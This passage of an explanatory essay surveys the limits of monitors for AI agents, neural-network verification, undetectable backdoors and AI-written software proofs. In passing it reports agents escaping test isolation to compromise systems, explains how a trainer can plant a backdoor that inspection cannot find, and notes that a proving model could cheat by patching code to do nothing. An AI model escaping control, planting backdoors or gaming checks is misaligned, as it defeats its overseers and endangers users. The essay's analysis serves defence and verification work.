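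The guarantee does not cover harm done by permitted actions. Fixed rules can stop an agent from contacting an unapproved service, but as *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) observes, they cannot stop it from sharing too much with an approved one. For example, an agent might have good reason to contact a restaurant's booking service, but not to send it the user's medical history. Labels help if somebody has marked the history as medical and written a rule about where medical data may go. According to ElBendary, fixed rules can check structure but cannot fully capture judgments about whether content is harmful or appropriate.

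The set of permitted actions can itself be wrong. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* says that verifying whether access rules express what users and administrators intended is an open research problem. In one of its cases, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown destinations but mistakenly exempted one. A monitor that enforced these rules perfectly would still let data out through the exempted command. CaMeL and similar designs need correct rules for each tool. *SPA* notes that their guarantees therefore depend on many separately written rules instead of one general rule about information flow.

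The guarantee also doesn't cover bad answers. An agent that recommends a dangerous dose to a patient in a chat window hasn't called a tool, so the monitor has no action to block. Uchibeke's system evaluates actions, not content, and Tallam's architecture likewise covers what an agent may do, not what a model might say. A monitor is therefore much less useful for a system that mainly gives advice.

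Finally, the guarantee lapses if an action can reach the outside world without passing through the monitor. Uchibeke's specification assumes that the runtime submits every tool call to the checker, and does not protect against a runtime that an attacker has compromised. Anderson stated similar assumptions in 1972, when the reference monitor depended on reliable user identification, physical security, protected communications and working hardware. It is hard to ensure that every action by a capable agent passes through the monitor. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents, in internal tests with reduced safeguards, got past their isolation through shared infrastructure and compromised systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The position paper therefore treats the model as a potential attacker of the monitor, which is a good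 reason to keep the monitor small.

### The cost in usefulness

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL's protection lowered success rates on a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, even without access rules. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, so better planning seems to recover part of it.

Access rules make an agent even less useful. Garby and colleagues report that switching them on halved CaMeL's usefulness on AgentDojo's banking tasks. In the tests for *SecureClaw* (2026), a competing system, CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, against 59 for SecureClaw. The SecureClaw team ran CaMeL's published code through an adapter, which may have put it at a disadvantage. When Nikolaou and colleagues tested CaMeL with the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, it completed 49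 of the 97. Estimates this far apart reflect the model and the set-up as much as the design, but CaMeL left about half or more of the ordinary tasks undone in every one of these tests.

Part of the loss arises because CaMeL's planning model writes the program that uses a tool's output without seeing that output, so it needs the output's format in advance. A request such as "do whatever the client asks in this email" is harder still, because the instructions are in text that the design keeps from the planner.

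Labels also spread. If an agent reads one sensitive file, a cautious system treats everything the agent then produces as sensitive and restricts other agents that receive the results. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this "label creep" in more than 9,000 tasks. It decreased when agents were linked directly, because data did not pass through intermediaries that would pick up the label, and when only a few agents had the sensitive tools. No arrangement eliminated it, and if every agent can contact every other, the number of links to monitor grows with the square of the number of agents. They conclude that such systems need a safe way to remove labels. The simulation had no such mechanism and used no real models, so it shows how labels spread under the strictest rules but does not measure what a deployed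 system would lose.

Some systems loosen the labels by tracking only the inputs that probably influenced an output. *APPA* (2026) keeps the strict labels and extends the reference monitor around them. Security can also increase the amount of text an agent processes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies these designs to agents that operate a computer's screen. The overhead in text processed was 1.88 times the unprotected agent's use for a version based on CaMeL and 29.6 times for one based on FIDES, which calls its planner again at every step.

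The usual way to recover usefulness is to ask the user whenever a rule would block an action. In a passage that Willison quotes, Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that users have to write and maintain the rules and may tire of approving exceptions. Willison fears that people who face constant requests will end up saying yes to everything. The access rule would then still work as written but protect no one, because the agent could do anything it requested. Fokou is instead concerned that an agent that needs constant supervision loses the value of being autonomous. Prudentia, a system built on FIDES, shows the labels and rules to the model so that it can plan around them and choose when to request approval.

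Defenders of hard limits can reply that agents with narrow tasks lose little usefulness. A refund agent needs only a few tools, its owner can list the permitted refund amounts and reasons in advance, and a request outside the list probably deserves a person's attention anyway. Similarly, a developer who builds a phone app for a fixed purpose can state which permissions it needs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that a general-purpose agent has no fixed purpose, because each user gives it a new task in ordinary language.

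The evidence only partly supports the reply. In the tests by Nikolaou and colleagues, which contained no attacks, CaMeL and its extension each blocked 6 of the 16 banking tasks but none of the 20 travel tasks. Banking is hardly a broader field than travel, so a more likely explanation is that ordinary banking work often uses untrusted data in sensitive actions. To pay a bill, for example, an agent has to take the account number from a document somebody else wrote. A rule strict enough to stop a forged invoice will also stop a genuine one until somebody confirms the number.

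## Proofs about the neural network itself

A monitor cannot stop a chatbot from recommending a dangerous dose, but a proof about the model might rule it out. A trained neural network is a fixed mathematical function. It multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple non-linear step, and repeats this layer by layer to produce an output. The weights and the layout of the layers describe that function completely, so a proof would at least have a definite subject.

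Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, state the problem for a network f as follows:

∀x ∈ X: ψ(f(x))

A proof about a neural network f shows that for every input x in a set X, the output f(x) has the property ψ. The property researchers study most is local robustness. They take an input that the network classifies correctly, such as a photograph of a stop sign, and try to prove that the network gives the same label to every image within a small distance of it.

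### Interval bounds

The simplest method replaces each number in the network with an interval that is certain to contain it. Many networks use ReLU as their non-linear step, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers alone: ReLU(x) = max(0, x). Take a tiny network with two inputs:

y = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

Suppose a lies in [0.9, 1.1] and b in [0.4, 0.6].

1. The difference a − b is smallest at 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and largest at 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7, so it lies in [0.3, 0.7].
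2. The difference b − a therefore lies in [−0.7, −0.3].
3. ReLU leaves [0.3, 0.7] unchanged and turns [−0.7, −0.3] into [0, 0].
4. Adding the two gives y in [0.3, 0.7].

A few subtractions cover infinitely many inputs. The answer is also exact here, because the network computes the distance between a and b, and that distance reaches both 0.3 and 0.7.

The computed interval is often much too wide. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is always 0. For x in [0, 1], each term lies in [0, 1], so the method subtracts one interval from the other and returns [−1, 1]. It does not account for both terms using the same x, so it includes the impossible case where one is 0 and the other is 1. The result is still sound because the interval contains the true value, but it is too wide to prove that the output stays below 0.5.

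Such errors grow with the depth of the network. Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced sharper bounds with intervals in parts of the calculation for some digit-recognition networks. The final bounds changed by up to 5.64 in a four-layer network and by up to 792 in a six-layer one.

A method called CROWN gets sharper bounds by tracking how each quantity depends on the original input. When x is in [0, 1], ReLU(x) is x, so CROWN computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) as x − x = 0. When x is in [−1, 1], ReLU has a bend at 0, and CROWN encloses it between two straight lines. With x/2 as the lower line and (x + 1)/2 as the upper one, CROWN bounds the difference between −0.5 and 0.5. This range is half as wide as the interval answer, though still not 0.

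### Exact answers and their cost

Splitting the problem into cases removes the remaining error. If x is negative, both terms are 0, and if x is zero or more, both are x, so the difference is always 0. This method is called branch and bound. It computes bounds, and wherever they are too loose to settle the question, it divides the inputs into smaller regions or considers a particular ReLU's on and off cases separately, then tries again on each part. Given enough time and memory, it either proves the property or finds a counterexample, an input that violates it.

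Constraint solvers use a related method to reach exact answers. They represent the network as a set of equations in which each ReLU satisfies one of two conditions (input negative and output zero, or output equal to input), add the condition that the property fails, and search for a solution. If none exists, the property holds. Once every ReLU is fixed as on or off, the network is linear and the remaining problem is easy. But a network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ on/off combinations, about 2 followed by 90 zeros, so a solver is only practical if it can rule out enormous numbers of them at a time.

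There is good reason to think that no method avoids this in every case. Vorobyov and Ilyushin credit the paper on Reluplex, an early solver, with proving that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. The proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "p or not q or r". Nobody knows a fast method that always works for 3-SAT, and a ReLU network can encode any such list. With true written as 1 and false as 0, the neuron ReLU(q − p − r) outputs 1 if the example clause fails and 0 if it holds. Inputs between 0 and 1 are neither true nor false, and two more neurons per variable detect them, since ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. All these quantities can be zero at once exactly when the clauses can all be satisfied, so a verifier that was always fast would solve 3-SAT fast as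 well. Since a counterexample is also easy to check by running the network on it, the search for one is NP-complete.

This describes the worst case, and many practical problems are far easier. The situation is worse for programs in general, because no algorithm can answer every such question about them.

### Randomised smoothing

Another approach leaves the weights alone and changes how people use the network. Instead of classifying an image once, the user makes many copies, adds random noise to each, and takes the label that the network gives most often. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that this "smoothed" classifier keeps its answer for every input within distance R, where

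R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise, and p is a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, which must be above one half. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and the guaranteed distance is about 0.64.

The formula works because moving the image by a distance d moves every noisy copy by d. At worst, this lowers the winning label's probability from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than R.

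Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so users estimate it by sampling. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9 percent confidence, and R is about 1.23 for the same noise. The guarantee is statistical and applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the network on its own. The method's great advantage is that it works on networks of any size, provided there is enough computing power for a thousand runs per answer. More noise increases R but also makes the images harder to recognise.

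### What current tools can handle

An annual competition gives a fair picture of how far exact and bound-based methods have come. The report by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, covers 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, which its developers built in two months using mostly Claude Code, settled 3,108. These are some of the networks:

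| Network's task | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Advise aircraft on turns to avoid collisions | 13,000 | Advice meets ten written conditions |
| Predict settings for a power grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | Physical limits hold within a tolerance |
| Classify small images with a transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | Label stays the same if colour values change by up to 1/255 |
| Classify photographs (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | Label stays the same if between one and all 150,528 input values change |

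The high success rate partly reflects the choice of problems. VGGNet-16 appears in only 18 of them, and the networks in the transformer benchmark are shallow and narrow by design. Another benchmark includes image generators of up to 68 million parameters, some with transformer layers, but only five input numbers vary. The input changes can also be tiny. One benchmark tests whether a robot's camera still recognises an object after moving about a hundredth of a millimetre.

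In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark put a large language model at roughly a trillion parameters, about 7,000 times the size of VGGNet-16 and 13 million times the size of the networks in the transformer benchmark. Work on language models has started, and Ladner and colleagues cite a 2026 paper on ZonoGPT, a method aimed at large GPT models. Memory is one obstacle. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that the weights of a single wide layer can take 4 gigabytes, before the verifier stores anything of its own. They cut the peak memory on each graphics processor from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes by splitting the work between two. More hardware eases the memory problem but does little to tighten loose bounds or reduce the number of cases to search.

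Robustness is hard to prove even for small networks. Ladner and colleagues report results for image classifiers trained to be easy to certify. On a dataset with ten kinds of object, where colour values could change by up to 8/255, the standard version labelled 57 percent of the images correctly, and the verifier could certify 35 percent. For a wider network with a smaller permitted change, the verifier did not finish 14 percent of the problems within the 1,000-second limit.

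A proof about a network also depends on the verifier being correct. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner had one such failure and the fourth-placed tool had 94. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, but a verdict that no counterexample exists usually comes without a proof certificate. The organisers hope to require these certificates eventually. Many verifiers also reason about exact real numbers, while computers run networks with rounded ones, so a proof may not hold for the network as it actually runs.

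### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

The methods so far use little more than the network's layout and weights. Someone who knew the algorithm the network had learned could perhaps write a much shorter proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on 151 small transformers, each trained to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer the algorithm inside a trained network. Each transformer had learned a simple algorithm, attending far more to larger numbers and copying whatever it attended to.

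Running the network on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs proves its exact average accuracy, 99.92 percent, and takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. Gross and colleagues then used the network's structure to show that if it is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the rest. This proof takes about 2²⁵ operations, some four million times fewer, but guarantees only that the accuracy is at least 95.3 percent. Shorter proofs that relied on more of the explanation took about 2²¹ operations. The best guarantee from the basic version of these was 70.2 percent, and some further shortcuts guaranteed practically nothing.

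The guarantees weakened because the explanation was incomplete. Parts of the network looked like noise, and the prover has to assume that unexplained noise combines in the worst possible way. The actual errors were tiny, but the worst-case errors multiplied from one matrix to the next. This is the ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) problem on a larger scale. Without knowing how two quantities are related, the prover has to allow for combinations that never happen. Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why the errors don't accumulate.

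Later work has mostly used such proofs to judge explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied the method to networks that had learned to combine permutations, and a better explanation of them yielded shorter proofs of tighter bounds. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to measure how accurate and simple an explanation is. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) tries to automate the procedure using features that a separate program extracts from a network. Its authors do not expect a useful performance guarantee from those features alone, so they use how far the guarantee falls short to measure how much the features leave unexplained. This is a sensible use of the method, but it is still far from certifying a large model.

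### Extracting the algorithm

If the algorithm is simple enough to write down, the network becomes unnecessary. In Tegmark's addition example, a recurrent network, which processes its input one step at a time, added binary numbers. The code extracted from it was in Python, and the researchers proved the algorithm correct in Dafny, a language for verified programs.

The proof is an induction like the one for the thermostat. Suppose the code has processed the last n digits of both numbers. Let A and B be the values of those digits, S the value of the digits written so far, and c the carry. The invariant is:

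A + B = S + 2ⁿc

At the start everything is 0, so the invariant holds. At each step the code reads digits a and b and computes a + b + c = d + 2c′, where d is the digit it writes and c′ is the new carry. The left side was S + 2ⁿc and grows by 2ⁿ(a + b), so it becomes S + 2ⁿ(a + b + c), which equals (S + 2ⁿd) + 2ⁿ⁺¹c′. This is the invariant for n + 1 digits, so the code adds numbers of any length correctly.

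None of this proves anything about the network, which might still go wrong on some very long number. Tegmark's plan avoids this problem by using machine learning only to find the algorithm, then running the verified code instead of the network. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested MIPS, an automated method for finding such algorithms, on 62 algorithmic tasks that a recurrent network can learn. It produced a working program for 32 of them, including 13 that GPT-4 could not solve.

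Addition suits the plan unusually well because it has a short algorithm and an exact definition of a correct answer. Tegmark expects that most of a language model's parameters store facts, and that researchers could therefore separate out a small algorithmic part and prove things about it. Even if he is right, the facts would matter for safety, because a verified program that looks up a drug dose correctly will still give dangerous advice if the stored dose is wrong.

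### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

A buyer may have a network's weights without knowing whether the people who trained it were honest. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm plants a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key get a loan approved by slightly changing the application, for instance the last digits of the amount. The paper proves that the firm can make such a backdoor undetectable, under standard cryptographic assumptions.

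One of their constructions works for any classifier. The firm adds a routine that reads part of each input as a digital signature and overrides the normal answer if the signature is valid. Forging a signature without the key is infeasible, so nobody else can find an input on which the altered model behaves differently from the original. Testing will not reveal the backdoor, though someone who reads the weights might notice the routine.

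Reading the weights does not help detect the backdoor in their other construction. It applies to networks with a single hidden layer that multiplies the input by random numbers and takes cosines of the results. Training adjusts only the weights after that layer. The firm can follow the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers. It chooses them so that adding the key to an input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every hidden value changes sign, and so does the final decision. Without the key, telling these numbers from ordinary random ones would mean solving lattice problems that also underlie encryption designed to resist quantum computers. A similar construction for ReLU networks assumes that a different problem is hard.

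For networks like these, an inspection that finds no backdoor is no evidence that none exists. The result also limits proofs of robustness. A sound verifier can never certify the backdoored network against changes as large as the key, because such changes alter its decisions. If an efficient verifier regularly certified the clean version, its verdicts would distinguish the two, which the theorem rules out. It must therefore fail to certify almost all the clean networks too, so an honest firm cannot clear itself by running such a verifier on the finished weights. An exact verifier could still clear the firm, but it would take impractically long.

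The 2022 result does not show that every network can hide a backdoor from someone who reads its weights. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether the backdoor hidden in the random numbers would survive further training. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends undetectable backdoors to a restricted class of deep networks. It uses a different kind of backdoor, which makes very different inputs produce nearly the same output. Both results concern a dishonest trainer who controls the random numbers, so a buyer who supplied those numbers and could verify the training would block the attack. Neither result establishes how hard it is to find harmful behaviour that nobody planted.

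A defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) give the example of a program for modular arithmetic that is wrong on a random 15 percent of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u and asks the program for x + u, then y − u, then the sum of the two answers. Each of these three calculations is wrong about 15 percent of the time, so the final answer is wrong at most about 45 percent of the time. Repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the majority answer therefore gives the right result almost every time. The paper proves similar results for models when the correct answers nearly follow a linear or polynomial rule, or belong to a certain class of yes-or-no functions. Nobody has shown that good chatbot answers have that kind of structure. *Backdoor defense, learnability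 and obfuscation* (2024) also proves that efficient defence is impossible for classes of functions rich enough to hide how a program works.

Randomised smoothing neutralises a backdoor if the key changes the input by much less than the noise does, but a trainer who knows the noise level can design a key that makes larger changes.

### Stable outputs and harmless outputs

Even if a verifier could prove local robustness for the largest models, the proof would not show that they are safe. Local robustness only compares a network's outputs with one another, and those outputs can be consistently wrong. A filter that labels every message "harmless" would pass because its output never changes. So would a chatbot that recommends the same fatal dose however the patient words the question.

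One of the competition's benchmarks comes close to the kind of safety people want from a chatbot. It includes a small classifier for recognising when users ask whether they are talking to a machine. For each such question, the researchers generate rephrasings, use a language model to turn each one into a point defined by 30 numbers, and take the smallest box that contains all the points. The verifier then tries to prove that the classifier labels every point in the box as this kind of question. A new rephrasing may fall outside the box, and the proof does not cover the language model that produces the numbers. Even without these gaps, the proof would guarantee only that the system recognises the question, and the chatbot could still answer that it is human.

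Proofs can establish more than stability when harm can be determined from a network's numerical outputs. For the power-grid networks, the verifier checks whether the predicted settings would overload a line or push a generator past its limits, which is close to what an engineer means by unsafe. A language model's outputs are words, and the same instructions for mixing two chemicals may help one reader clean a drain and another poison a neighbour. Proving that the model's answers are harmless would first require a definition of harm precise enough to put in place of ψ.

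## Machine-checked proofs about ordinary software

The strongest machine-checked guarantees so far concern ordinary software, because engineers can write down exactly what it should do. For example, they can specify how an operating system should respond to a memory request without having to define harm.

### seL4 and CompCert

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that shares out memory and keeps programs apart. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia proved that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code do nothing that a formal specification of the kernel forbids. Computer scientists call this relation refinement. With B for the set of possible behaviours:

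B(code) ⊆ B(specification)

A safety property that holds for everything the specification allows therefore holds for the code too. To show that a program cannot change memory it has no permission to write to, the team could reason about the specification, which is much simpler than the C code.

A kernel can meet its specification and still leak secrets. If the specification lets the kernel answer some request with any number, code that answers with another program's password still obeys it. The team had to remove this kind of freedom from the specification before proving that the kernel keeps secrets. That proof leaves out timing, so one program might still learn something from how long another takes.

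The 2009 proof assumed that the C compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and some hand-written assembly code were correct. Later work removed the assumption about the compiler by comparing the machine code directly with the C code. *Pre-QED* puts the verification effort at about twenty person-years, compared with two for building the kernel. Langley (2026) writes in *We have proof automation now* that the proof has more than 20 times as many lines as the C code.

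CompCert, a C compiler by Xavier Leroy and colleagues in France, comes with a proof about translation. For any C program whose behaviour the language defines:

B(machine code) ⊆ B(C program)

The two results fit together because if the C program refines its specification and the compiler preserves this, the machine code refines the specification too. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) reports eight lines of proof for each line of the compiler. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah reported hundreds of bugs in C compilers, found by compiling randomly generated programs. The errors they found in CompCert were all in parts that the proof did not cover. But CompCert does not correct mistakes in the program it translates, so if the C code overcharges customers, the machine code will too.

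DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested such guarantees against real attackers in a programme called HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems). Engineers rebuilt the mission computer of Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot, around seL4, and put an ordinary Linux system in one compartment. A red team hired to break in started with full control of that compartment and could not get out of it or disrupt the flight. The Linux system could be left unverified because the guarantee covered only what that system could reach. Anderson had good reason in 1972 to give failed attacks little weight on their own, but they are stronger evidence alongside a proof, because attackers work on the real machine and so test the proof's assumptions about hardware and configuration.

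### AI models as proof writers

Verifying fewer than 9,000 lines of code took twenty person-years, which is more work than most projects could take on. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to make verification mainstream, because a language model can try again whenever the proof checker rejects its proof.

In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc and colleagues gave language models thousands of formal specifications and asked for code with a proof that it met them. The models succeeded on 82 percent of the problems in the language Dafny, 44 percent in Verus and 27 percent in Lean. Part of the gap arises because Dafny and Verus pass much of the work to an automatic solver, while Lean needs a more detailed proof. But relying on a solver means trusting more code. Slides from the Topos Institute estimate Verus's trusted base at about 2 million lines, some 250 times the size of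 Lean's kernel, because it includes the solver and the Rust compiler.

Those success rates are now out of date. In *lf-lean*, a project by the formal-methods company Theorem, AI models translated 97 percent of the 1,276 statements in a Rocq textbook and proved the translations correct without help. People solved six very hard ones in about two person-days, and the models then finished the rest. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes a much larger project, in which Claude agents wrote a complete Lean proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof is 13 million lines long, and the human mathematical input was an occasional instruction about what to do next.

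*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports that AI agents verified xv6, a small teaching operating system. The proof takes 1.6 million lines of Rocq for 6,657 lines of C and assembly. That is about 240 lines of proof per line of code, roughly ten times seL4's ratio. The proof also reaches a lower level than seL4's, covering the bytes of the compiled kernel and a model of the hardware devices. One of its theorems is that if a user types "echo hello world", the only output the system can produce is "hello world". As worded, this is a safety property, so a system that printed nothing would also satisfy it.

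The xv6 proof turned up 11 bugs in the kernel and one in the standard mathematical model of the RISC-V processor, which is part of the trusted base.

### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

Most software has no formal specification, but a lot of it has fuzz tests. A fuzz test feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs and waits for a crash. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests on open-source libraries, the shared components from which programmers build other software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), a joint project with Theorem also known as OSS-Verify, used these tests as a source of theorems for 123 libraries. *Pre-QED*, whose authors know fuzzing well and criticise the approach, sets out the procedure:

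1. A compiler combines the library and one of its fuzz tests into a single RISC-V program. It adds checks that make an invalid memory access crash the program instead of silently corrupting data.
2. A tool joins this program to mathematical models of the processor and of Linux, and generates the theorem that the program never crashes. Nobody writes any part of the theorem by hand.
3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
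4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library. The tool then generates a new theorem for the patched program, and Claude tries to prove that.

The fourth step gives the model an easy way to cheat, because a program that does nothing never crashes. The researchers therefore penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and audited a log of every change.

The project covered 239 entry points, the fuzz tests through which data enters a library. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, says that the proofs total about 180 million lines, with some 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 processor instructions. No one will read the proofs,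 and people need to read only the theorem and the trusted base.

A proof can cover every possible input, while a fuzz test tries only a tiny sample. The number of possible 64 MB files has more than 150 million digits. Fuzzers also favour short inputs because they run faster. Claude found hundreds of bugs in libraries that people had been fuzzing for years, including some that only an input of tens of megabytes can trigger. One was a memory error in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured text.

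The guarantee has narrow conditions:

- The input is smaller than 64 MB. Anyone can raise the limit, but then has to generate the theorem and prove it again.
- The program runs in a single thread, so the proof says nothing about two parts of it interfering with each other.
- All the code is in one file, with nothing loaded from elsewhere while the program runs.
- The processor and Linux behave as their models describe, and the program keeps to a fixed memory budget.

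Most servers and laptops use x86 or Arm processors instead of RISC-V. Each proof is about one particular file of machine code, so it doesn't automatically carry over to the version of the library a user has installed. Where Claude had to patch a bug, the theorem is about the patched library, and users of the old one don't benefit until its maintainers accept the patch.

Other researchers are working to extend proofs to more processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers a complete Linux process on x86, which the two companies believe is the first for a program built with Linux's usual C library. More work can remove limits of this kind, but those that come from the theorem itself are harder to remove.

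### What a crash test leaves out

To illustrate the problem, *Pre-QED* uses a small library that reads data in pieces. Its three functions open a data source, read from it and close it. The fuzz test opens the source, reads once and closes it, and a proof shows that this sequence doesn't crash on any input up to 64 MB.

Now suppose the source holds 64 bytes and a program reads 40 of them, then asks for 40 more. The library should shorten the second request to the 24 bytes that are left, but it compares the request with the total size, 64, and lets it through. The program then reads 16 bytes past the end, into memory that may hold someone's password. The proof is correct, but its theorem covers only programs that read once, and the library is meant for reading in pieces.

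The remedy in *Pre-QED* is a test that treats its input as a list of instructions, such as "open, read 40, read 40, close". It allows every order of calls that the library's rules permit and no others. A proof about this test covers every program that follows the rules, and anyone attempting the proof would encounter the bug. The authors used AI agents to write such tests for 29 libraries, checked them by hand, and published them as a challenge. Proofs about these tests will be harder, because the prover has to handle call sequences of any length.

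Even that theorem would cover only crashes. A shop's refund program can run without crashing and still add the refund to the customer's bill instead of subtracting it. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with such logic bugs, in which software breaks the unstated rules for how it should work. These bugs rarely trigger the signals that automated tools check for. Anthropic tried four ways of using language models to look for them, and the simplest worked best. Such searches are useful, but finding no bugs doesn't prove that there are none.

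Some fuzz tests check more than crashes. A common one compresses data, decompresses it and compares the result with the original. Proving that this test never fails doesn't prove that the compressor works, because a program that copies its input unchanged would pass every time without making the data any smaller.

It is better to prove that a program meets a written standard. According to OpenNET, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code, which handles compressed data, meets the published standard for the format. This theorem is much closer to what users need, since other programs rely on the same standard. But few programs have a written standard. Andrews and Zhang (2026) point out in *Formalizing CPython* that even Python, one of the most popular programming languages, has no precise written definition. In practice, the behavior of CPython, its main implementation, defines the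 language.

In one project, AI agents copied CPython's functions into Lean line by line and tested each copy against the real program on tens of thousands of inputs before proving anything about it. By November 2026 the agents had finished 4,071 functions, 16 percent of the total, and the proofs had led to 418 bug reports. About 55 of these bugs can crash Python or corrupt its memory. Anthropic instead had Claude write a new interpreter for part of Python, with a proof that it matches a formal description of CPython's behaviour. The new interpreter and CPython agreed on 99.95 percent of 1.7 million random programs, and the roughly 850 disagreements were known edge cases. This test was needed because no proof could show that the formal description matched CPython.

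### Auditing what was proved

For these reasons Tolmach and Klaus hold that the main difficulty has moved from finding proofs to choosing specifications, models and assumptions. In one case they discuss, an engineer at Anthropic used a couple of short prompts to ask Claude to formalise one of the company's software packages, and got 16 proposed fixes for bugs. They welcome the result but deny that it answers whether the code is correct. Finding bugs demands much less of a specification than showing that none remain. If a rough specification leads to a suspected bug, an engineer can run the real program and see whether it fails. A claim that no bugs remain depends on the specification being right, and no quick experiment can confirm it.

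Fermat's Last Theorem is the easy case for an auditor. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Mathematicians had already written this statement in Lean, and a program confirmed that Claude's 13 million lines prove it. With software, somebody usually has to write the statement. If the AI system that wrote the code also writes the specification, it may make the same mistake in both.

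*libshrincs* (2026) shows what a human audit can look like. It is a C implementation of part of a signature scheme proposed for Bitcoin, with proofs written mostly by language models. The author asks reviewers to judge whether the definitions describe the intended scheme, whether the assumptions are right, and whether the theorem gives a useful bound. The last check matters because a theorem that only limits a forger's chance of success to at most 1 is true of every signature scheme. The author also wrote a tutorial for reviewers who don't know Rocq, which seems sensible because the people who understand a system's purpose can seldom read its formal specification.

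Auditors can also test the specification by breaking the program on purpose, for instance by making the refund program add instead of subtract, and checking whether the proof still succeeds. If it does, the specification is too weak. This catches only the weaknesses somebody thinks to try, but it takes little effort, and AI models can do much of it.

Claims that software is "verified" also need checking. In February 2026, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* continued a public quarrel over cryptographic libraries by Cryspen, a company that sells high-assurance code. Symbolic Software had published five vulnerabilities in the libraries, and it accuses Cryspen of closing its proposed fixes and blocking its account. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* replies that verification can remove whole classes of bugs from large parts of a codebase, so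 that reviewers can concentrate on the rest. That is true, but it helps only reviewers who know which parts are unverified. Cryspen has since begun to rewrite its documentation to make this distinction clearer. The Ethereum Foundation has also published a list of gaps, some newly discovered, in the verification of a system for producing cryptographic proofs.

The proof tools also need checking. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a false proof that Lean accepted. Lean can evaluate an expression normally or, for speed, by running compiled code. For one piece of text, normal evaluation gave an empty result, while the compiled code gave a sentence. That contradiction was enough to "prove" the theorem. Lean's developers merged a first fix about three hours after the report and closed the issue five days later. A proof that uses compiled code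 has to declare an extra axiom, so an auditor can spot the risk by listing the proof's axioms. Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

### Verified software around an AI model

People need to understand only the specification and the trusted base of a machine-written proof, which relaxes but doesn't remove Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be small. A typical program in the Anthropic study had 18,000 instructions and ran in a single thread. GCOS III, the system that Anderson found too large, was more than ten times that size, and no operating system of its kind runs in a single thread. But the checker that compares an agent's refund with its limit can be much smaller than 18,000 instructions, so a full proof of it looks quite feasible.

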